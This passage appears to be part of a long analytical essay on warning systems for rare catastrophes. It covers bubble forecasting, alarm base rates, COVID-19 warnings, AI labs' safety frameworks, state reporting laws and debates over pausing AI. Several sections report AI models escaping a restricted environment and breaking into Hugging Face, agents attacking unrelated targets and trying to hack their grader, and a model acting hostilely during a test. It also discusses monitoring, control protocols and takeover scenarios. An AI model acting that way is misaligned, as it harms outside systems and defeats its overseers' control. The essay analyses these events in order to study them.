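The bubble is most likely to end at the critical time, t_c. B is negative and β lies between 0 and 1, so growth speeds up as t_c approaches. If β is 1/3 and we ignore the last term, the price grows four times as fast one month before t_c as it did eight months before. The last term adds swings that become more frequent. With ω at 6.36, a typical value in past studies, each swing lasts about 37% as long as the one before, so peaks might come 27, 10 and 3.7 months before t_c.

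In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette lists warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before large falls in Chinese shares as successes. A forecaster's own list of successes is weak evidence, but his group also designed a better test. From 2009 they wrote down forecasts, published only a digital fingerprint of each document, and revealed the documents about six months later, so that nobody could alter a forecast or leave out the failures.

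The first round had four forecasts. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) report that Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the predicted period. An index of European company bonds had done so just before the forecast, and the result for cotton was unclear. Either a slowdown or a crash counted as a change of course. The group did not establish how often a randomly chosen period of the same length would contain such a change, so two successes out of four are hard to interpret.

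A later round of forecasts identified 27 bubbles and gave likely end dates for 25 of them. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) graded the results with a score it describes as "somewhat subjective". Most of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last price used in the forecasts, but several prices falling in the same week provide little more evidence than one. Some of the predicted periods had also begun before the forecast was made. For the main Bombay share index, the wider predicted period ran from 27 October to 10 December, although the forecast used data up to 10 November.

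*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) fitted the formula to 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had parameter values in the ranges that Sornette's group had said were typical of bubbles. The explanation based on investors' expectations also implies that the expected price should rise throughout a bubble, but early fits broke that condition.

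A formula with seven adjustable numbers can match many price curves closely, so a close match is poor evidence of a coming crash. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated networks. The method gave early and accurate warnings when the failure process had the accelerating swings, but it could also closely fit data without them, creating false confidence. The paper recommends checking that several complete swings are visible before trusting the predicted date. Sornette's published forecasts do not establish that his method can reliably predict market crashes, though dragon kings may well exist.

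### When a mostly false alarm is worth acting on

Even a much better indicator than any of these would usually be wrong about a very rare event. Suppose that a disaster happens once in 1,000 years, and that an alarm catches 90 per cent of cases and sounds falsely in 5 per cent of quiet years. Over 100,000 years:

- There are about 100 disasters, and the alarm sounds for 90 of them.
- There are 99,900 quiet years, and the alarm sounds in 4,995 of them.
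- The alarm is therefore right 90 times out of 5,085, or 1.8 per cent of the time.

If the disaster happened once in ten years instead, the same alarm would be right two-thirds of the time. The alarm is wrong so often mainly because the event is rare. Tetlock and colleagues' trade-off between true and false alarms also applies here.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of disaster about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. Rising variance in the ice-core record detected 5.4 per cent of transitions, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An alarm with those rates would raise the probability only from 0.1 to 0.108 per cent.

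Whether to act depends on what the action costs. Suppose an evacuation costs $10 million and averts a $1,000 million loss if the disaster comes. Evacuating after an alarm averts $17.7 million on average, so it is worthwhile even though more than 98 evacuations in 100 are unnecessary. Evacuating every year would avert only $1 million a year on average, less than the $10 million cost. With this alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the loss it would avert is more than about 57 times its cost.

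Scientists usually treat a false positive as worse than a missed effect, and Boettiger and Hastings warn that standard statistical tests reflect this priority. It is sensible for publishing discoveries but dangerous when the missed effect could be a catastrophe.

People can also respond in stages. The first alarm might trigger only an inspection. If the inspection is as accurate as the alarm and their errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 100 disasters and about 250 of the false alarms. When both indicate a disaster, the probability of one is about 24 per cent, enough to justify a much more expensive response. The inspection adds less if it relies on the same faulty gauge as the alarm.

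False alarms do further harm if people stop responding to them. If half the residents ignored the order to evacuate but the operation cost as much as before, it would avert only $8.8 million in losses on average, less than it cost. Cheap first steps that disturb few people help preserve trust in the alarm.

### The warnings about COVID-19

The first reports of COVID-19 arrived early enough for governments to act on them.

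- **30 December 2019:** Wuhan's health authority told hospitals to report cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaked, and ProMED, an international disease-alert service, circulated the news.
- **31 December:** The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak. Taiwan began health checks on passengers arriving from Wuhan.
- **11 January 2020:** Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus, which let laboratories elsewhere design tests.
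- **13 January:** Thailand confirmed the first case outside China.
- **20 January:** Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.
- **23 January:** China closed off Wuhan. The WHO's emergency committee could not agree on whether this was an international emergency.
- **30 January:** The WHO declared an international emergency, with 98 confirmed cases outside China.
- **9 March:** Italy announced a national lockdown. Britain followed two weeks later.

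The indicator worked within days, although Chinese officials slowed the flow of information. In early January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. The threshold caused more delay because the WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one, so committee members who wanted to raise a limited alarm could not.

The longest delay came between the decision and the action. The declaration of 30 January required little of governments, and many Western governments took their strongest measures only in March. If infections double every five days, a delay of forty days multiplies them by 2⁸, or 256.

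Hindsight makes the right response look more obvious than it was. Most clusters of unexplained pneumonia do not become pandemics, so a national lockdown on 31 December would have been a very expensive response to a probable false alarm. Taiwan's checks cost little and would have done little harm if the outbreak had faded. Other governments could likewise have ordered masks and prepared laboratories in January without believing a pandemic was likely. They would have lost less time if they had agreed in advance which steps to take after a report of a new virus, after proof that it spread between people, and after the first case in their own country.

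### Safety frameworks as trigger plans

Several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written plans of this kind. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The table sets out OpenAI's plan as a warning chain, based on the framework and the company's statements about it.

| Link | What the plan provides |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests and expert assessments of dangerous abilities, including biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI itself |
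| Threshold | Two levels, High and Critical |
| Decision | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions |
| Action | At High, no release until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At Critical, safeguards must also do so during development |

A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

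A company that sets such thresholds early does not yet know which product they will delay. But the leaders who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient would also lose revenue from a delay. The word "sufficiently" leaves them discretion, much as the definition of an emergency did for the WHO's committee.

### The frameworks in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical cyber capability, the highest threshold in its plan. It had rated earlier models High. Under the plan, the company tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and began to monitor the model's actions throughout training and testing.

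The company acted without proof that Astra had reached the threshold. This is reasonable when a pause would do much less harm than it might prevent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff responsible. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the problem that delayed the WHO, because doubt leads to a pause instead of more discussion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

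Some of these measures came after an incident that the framework had not prevented. In July, models that OpenAI was testing or training escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not monitor every training and test run in which models could use tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack. If so, the company had adequate protection on its products but not in its own research systems.

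The incident also shows that the threshold can miss some dangers. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, yet its models did unauthorised damage. The rating measures what a model is able to do, not whether it will do it unprompted or whether its restricted environment will contain it. OpenAI distinguishes the risk of criminals misusing Astra from the risk of Astra taking harmful actions on its own, and notes that the second risk also exists during internal development.

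A cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the same problem in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, describes how an Anthropic model with internet access took hostile actions against a real software project during the test. The institute reports that no harm resulted. Some tests of dangerous abilities are therefore hazardous themselves, and safeguards that first apply at release come too late to cover them.

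People outside OpenAI also disagree about who now assesses catastrophic risks from its models. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported change as part of a restructuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) dates it to July and adds that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for a campaign group, cites the newspaper's account that senior researchers had moved into other teams.

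Both accounts could be partly true, since a team can keep its name after losing senior staff. Researchers spread across product teams might notice problems sooner but might find it harder to tell a manager that a launch must wait. Outsiders cannot judge which has happened without knowing who runs the tests and who those people report to.

Bilge also reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that capability, and it paused only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. The dispute shows that a trigger plan needs to specify what happens when the evidence is uncertain, because that is when people will most often have to use it.

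OpenAI's framework led the company to delay valuable work before anyone had shown that Astra was dangerous. But OpenAI itself chose the tests, set the threshold, judged the result and decided which work could resume. By 1 September it was preparing to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, and no outside body had to agree that these limits were enough. OpenAI acknowledged that they would also hinder some legitimate security work.

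### Duties to report incidents

Governments need to receive warnings before they can respond to them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily" told the administration of its plans. Three American states have begun to require some reporting.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. The New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and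 fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

These deadlines are far too long to help stop an attack in progress, which may take minutes. They mainly help officials and other developers learn from one company's failure before the next one. The deadlines also apply only to events that count as incidents. Under California's definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, except in some cases where the model deceives its developer to escape control. A break-in that hurts nobody may therefore go unreported, even if it is the best warning available.

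A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check the steps that come before any incident, including whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

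## Preparing for advanced AI

Advanced AI is a grey swan because several companies are openly trying to build machines that outperform people at almost every cognitive task, but nobody knows when they will succeed or how much will change. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the writer Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often make together. The first is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very quickly, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

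Someone can accept the first claim but reject the third, and would then prepare differently. If change takes decades, governments can correct many mistakes as they appear. If it takes a few years, they will mostly have to rely on the institutions and defences they have when it starts. Some consequences will probably be black swans at either speed.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities once AI does much of the research that improves it.

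1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. A model of a given ability becomes roughly ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
3. AI research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps well within one.
4. It will keep growing after that. In their conservative case, developers can no longer scale up training and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.
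5. A century of progress in a decade requires only about a 600-fold increase.

The last figure comes from an economic model in which the level of technology, A, grows at the rate

α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling effort makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. They set β at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With 4 per cent more researchers each year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Making it improve ten times as fast takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort (10^(1/0.75)), then growth of 40 per cent a year as ideas become harder to find. After ten years, effort is 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times its original level.

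MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a faster case, in which AI systems keep improving the software of their successors. They thought this had about an even chance of accelerating progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this feedback. He can see unreleased models that outsiders cannot. But even very fast progress in software would not determine how quickly other technologies can follow.

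### Where the estimate could fail

Most research needs laboratories, materials and time as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest far better. They also test a version of the model in which research effort is C^γ · P^(1−γ), where C is thinking, P is equipment and physical work, and γ is the weight given to thinking. Spending on research suggests a γ of about 0.7. The table shows this version's results if C grows fivefold a year and P does not grow.

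| Weight of thinking, γ | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 45 |

(For the first row, MacAskill and Moorhouse's own calculation gives slightly more than 300.) The claim of a century of progress in a decade therefore holds unless physical work matters more than thinking. However, the formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Adding researchers would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

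A footnote to the paper covers a scenario in which research increasingly has to wait for one experiment to finish before the next can start. Under this assumption, ten million times the research effort raises technological growth to 19.6 per cent a year, above the target of 15 per cent. This figure doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, and according to the footnote, the case is no longer clear once that is included.

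Another objection concerns the quality of AI researchers. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay that defends the estimate, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that steady gains in a model's accuracy require exponentially more computing power. The essay answers that progress would stall only if several long-running trends broke at once. But the 25-fold figure mostly counts copies of a model, and a million copies may be no better than one if the model cannot solve the problem.

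The average also doesn't show how progress differs between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. AI's recent proofs are consistent with fast progress in mathematics but are little evidence about slower fields. A health ministry and a cybersecurity agency should therefore expect progress at different speeds.

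Preparation would still be worthwhile even if the true figure were much lower. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed, and a little over four days at three times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been very different and much riskier.

### Which problems can wait

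MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could change the value of the future by at least a thousandth. Their list includes AI systems taking control from humans and new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and insect-sized drones. It also includes the use of AI to seize power, since a dictator with an automated army needs few human supporters. The other challenges are regimes that make their values permanent, the rights of digital minds, ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, damage to public reasoning, and sharing the new wealth.

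MacAskill and Moorhouse end their list with unknown unknowns, which might include most of the new technologies. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main problems. They therefore favour measures that improve decisions in general, rather than a separate plan for each danger.

A sceptic could reply that only alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend, needs work now. If superintelligence has the wrong goals, the other problems will not matter, and if it has the right ones, it can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it far faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. They propose working now when the answer to any of these questions is yes:

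| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Will the problem arrive before AI can help with it? | A small group uses AI to seize power, and then controls any superintelligence that comes later |
| Will the chance to act close early? | Countries are now setting rules on autonomous weapons and on property in space |
| Does the solution take years, whatever AI can do? | Governments need time to negotiate treaties and train officials |
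| Is agreement easier while nobody knows who will win? | The United States and China promise to respect each other's sovereignty, whichever develops superintelligence first |
| Can early work bring AI's help sooner, or to more people? | Governments remove rules that stop civil servants from using the best models |

Using this test requires forecasting the order in which AI will acquire its abilities, and that order may be harder to predict than the overall pace of progress. For example, a model that can help a general plan a coup might be developed before or after one that can help a court detect it.

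Early action can also make a mistake permanent. Granting legal rights to digital minds could prevent cruelty but could also help AI systems gain power. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this danger and mainly recommend research on which rights would be desirable.

The argument about sharing power has two weaknesses. Although a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources may well be better than a 20 per cent chance of all of them, a country that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning will demand a much larger share. The winner might also break its promise to share, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very difficult.

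They recommend several preparations that could start immediately. Developers could build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and decide in advance what a model should do if, for example, a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. Governments could agree on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that they don't keep waiting because each advance seems modest. Democratic countries could spread data centres and chip production among themselves so that no one country controls them all.

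MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of this preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance. That is fair for training officials, but moving chip factories is expensive. Spreading out chip production could also make it harder to slow all AI developers down later.

### Resilience, slowing down or stopping

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of a sudden transformation. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage takes time, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

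Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience by strengthening the places that attacks would hit, monitoring how people use AI, and supporting many independent defenders. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few organisations because that would create single points of failure. This advice works well if harm comes from people gradually using AI badly, but less well if it starts inside a developer's own computers and doesn't depend on anyone adopting the AI, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

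A further objection comes from David Krueger (2026), who argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this outcome is speculative and that acting on it could itself do harm. They therefore disagree mostly about how plausible extinction is, not about the value of resilience.

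Others want to slow AI down. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Amodei took up the idea in September. He cited the faster pace of progress and the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

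Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

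Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of that time about the dangers of more capable ones. Current models can deceive and carry out attacks, so he believes that studying them for one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators, and proposes a law that would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

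Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed the rules. Outside evaluators partly address this objection, provided that they can publish their findings and the company cannot dismiss them for it, though a law would address more of it.

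The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants development of advanced AI to stop. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stay near human level for long, citing AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days. It also argues that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that present methods will very probably give it the wrong ones. MIRI expects this to cause human extinction. It calls for an aggressive policy response, and its researchers have argued for an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence.

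The Go example supports the claim about speed but not the claim about goals, because a program that plays Go has no opportunity to seize power. MIRI and Amodei disagree mainly on whether people can learn to align superintelligence while building it. Amodei thinks they can, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Some researchers think there is very little time left to find out. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

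### The case against slowing

Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also argues against a full pause because it is infeasible and because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Opponents of any slowdown could use the same reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that regulation in one country could give the advantage to countries that ignore it.

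Rival countries may still have reasons to agree on rules for AI. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published by Transformer, the computer scientist says that each country wants the others to follow rules, and that this is how countries came to manage nuclear risks. The comparison is encouraging, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing, so an AI agreement would require new ways to check compliance.

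A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If developers stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the first developer to resume after two years could use more than six times as much computing power as before the pause. Limiting chip production too would avoid this jump, but at a much higher economic cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up some AI research now, because using up the easy software improvements early would leave less room for a sudden jump later. That could spread the change over a longer period, but it would also bring dangerous abilities sooner.

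Rushing AI development could end up slowing it. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could cause a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. Even someone who cares only about reaching AI's benefits quickly might therefore accept a modest delay for safety.

### Answers that arrive too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that waiting for these disputes to end is a mistake. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent, a rough estimate that reflects several basic disagreements. He expects these disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, so he wants development to pause now.

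*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, lists four skills that the essayist thinks would be enough for AI to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between many agents. Companies already train models for abilities close to these. The list makes the danger more concrete, but an AI with these skills would not necessarily have a reason to use them.

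Some important questions have been answered in time. In 2025 people could still doubt whether AI agents would jointly attack targets that nobody had given them, and the events of July 2026 ended that doubt without killing anyone. Irving's claim is stronger when applied to whether alignment will survive the step from human-level to superhuman AI. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said that the companies' plans might work but that compelling evidence is missing. Tests on weaker systems may not provide that evidence, just as tests with mild attacks on a password gave poor forecasts for stronger attacks.

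Late answers are a reason to pause if a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a mistaken launch. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, a two-year delay would lead to about 120 million more deaths, or 1.5 per cent of the population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

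If the risk is 50 per cent, delay is justified if it removes only 3 per cent of that risk, so Irving is right that his argument does not need a precise number. If the risk is 1 per cent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay by this count. Including future generations would favour delay much more strongly. But if less careful developers elsewhere took the lead during a pause in one country, the pause could increase the risk, and the comparison would then favour continuing.

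Researchers also have to use a pause to gather the missing evidence. If only a superhuman system can show whether alignment works on superhuman systems, they will never find out by waiting. Irving therefore wants a much broader range of theoretical and experimental research while development slows. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years but accepts that it might take ten or twenty. He makes a good case for acting before the disputes are settled and for building the means for countries to slow down together, but a less convincing one for a single country stopping alone.

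### Defences that come before the attacks

People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree to develop defences against new weapons before those weapons exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for engineered pathogens by installing lamps that disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light (far-UVC), stockpiling advanced protective equipment, and tracking new diseases. These measures would help whether a pathogen came from nature, a terrorist or an AI system, but not against an AI that gained power by persuading officials.

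Partial protection may achieve much less than full protection. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without protective measures. If the measures prevent 60 per cent of infections, each person still infects 1.2 others, and new cases grow about sixfold over ten rounds of infection. If they prevent 70 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others, and new cases fall by about two-thirds. This reasoning holds for any airborne disease, but preparedness scores correlated only weakly with COVID-19 deaths, which is a reason to test equipment in ordinary buildings before relying on it.

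Some defences are themselves dangerous. A country with a reliable missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the shield was ready. Surveillance that catches bioterrorists can also help a government find dissenters. Germicidal lamps and masks don't carry these risks, which is a good reason to start with them.

Defenders can also use the period when only a few developers have a new ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years. If using a dangerous ability cost $10 million at first and the price fell tenfold a year, it would cost $10,000 after three years. A developer could give first access to such an ability to the people who maintain essential software, so they could find and fix flaws.

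Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers can find 80 per cent of them. If defenders have fixed a random 80 per cent of all the flaws, attackers can still find 160. If defenders have fixed 99 per cent, attackers can still find eight, and one may be enough to break in. Defenders therefore also need to limit how much damage a single break-in can do. This would help against criminals, hostile states and escaped AI systems, and would be useful even if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

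The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI helped find flaws in PHP, but attackers were exploiting them within days, and hurried patching contributed to an outage at the NSA. Early access can also leave out small hospitals and poorer countries, and its advantage disappears as soon as someone steals the model.

Biosecurity has a similar weak point in the companies that make DNA to order. They can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but screening stops working if customers can make the DNA themselves or design a harmful sequence that it does not detect. A detailed public list of what to look for could also help an attacker.

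### Governments, scenarios and exercises

Governments need people who understand AI well enough to judge a company's claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend higher salaries for specialists, less reliance on formal qualifications, and secure access to the best models for officials who handle sensitive work. Slow procedures can do harm even when officials know what to do. In 2020 the key American meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the regulator had to give at least fifteen days' public notice.

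Technical skill helps at almost any speed of progress, but it does not guarantee good decisions. Specialists who come from AI companies may share their former employers' assumptions. Officials who depend on one company's model for advice may find it hard to restrain that company. A technically capable state could also use AI to control its citizens.

Scenario work is one way to find gaps in a plan. Blanchette and Vaast (2026), in *Cyber attacks?*, want developers to use the time gained by slowing down for "anticipatory thinking", which means looking for unlikely but very harmful failures before they happen. They contrast this with fixing each fault after it appears. For example, a team testing an AI agent could assume that it has escaped, work backwards to how it got out, and add a safeguard at each step. *The Anticipatory Paradigm* also proposes including such thinking in evaluations of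 AI systems.

The method can help a team prepare for unprecedented events, but only those that someone on the team can imagine. It can also mislead, because adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening as described. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers critics who say that such speculation feeds hype and distracts from present harms. It recommends considering only futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now, which makes the exercise more reliable but leaves out the strangest outcomes.

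Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that the assumptions behind such planning tend to serve particular interests. For example, a company might prefer scenarios in which only its own models can stop a hostile state. Consulting outsiders helps, but it takes time. Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) compared established methods for governing new technology with the very fast progress in the *AI 2027* scenario, and concluded that these methods may be too slow to have much influence. That is a reason to hold these discussions now.

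Governments have begun to make emergency plans for AI, mostly for problems they already know about. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises with AI companies and other organisations in 2024, and used them to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to add AI to its plans for responding to cyber incidents. Both documents treat AI mainly as something that attackers might target or misuse, so they are less useful if the AI system is the attacker and its developer has lost control of it.

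Planning has since broadened. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A RAND strategy paper recommends preparing "break-glass" plans for AI crises, tools to verify international agreements, and experts who can regulate the technology. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in his newsletter *Import AI 473* that RAND wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which path AI will take.

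An exercise can reveal faults that are hard to see in a written plan. Suppose that shutting down a group of data centres requires the consent of ten officials, and that each is independently reachable within an hour 90 per cent of the time. All ten will be reachable within the hour only about 35 per cent of the time. If any three of them can authorise the shutdown, the plan will almost never fail because officials can't be reached. Officials can discover the problem in an afternoon's exercise, and can also find out whether the shutdown would cut off a hospital.

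Rules that let three people act quickly also make it easier for them to abuse their power, so emergency powers should expire after a few days unless a legislature renews them. A country that suddenly shut down its data centres or moved its forces to protect them might alarm a rival that did not know why, so the exercise should include the hotline.
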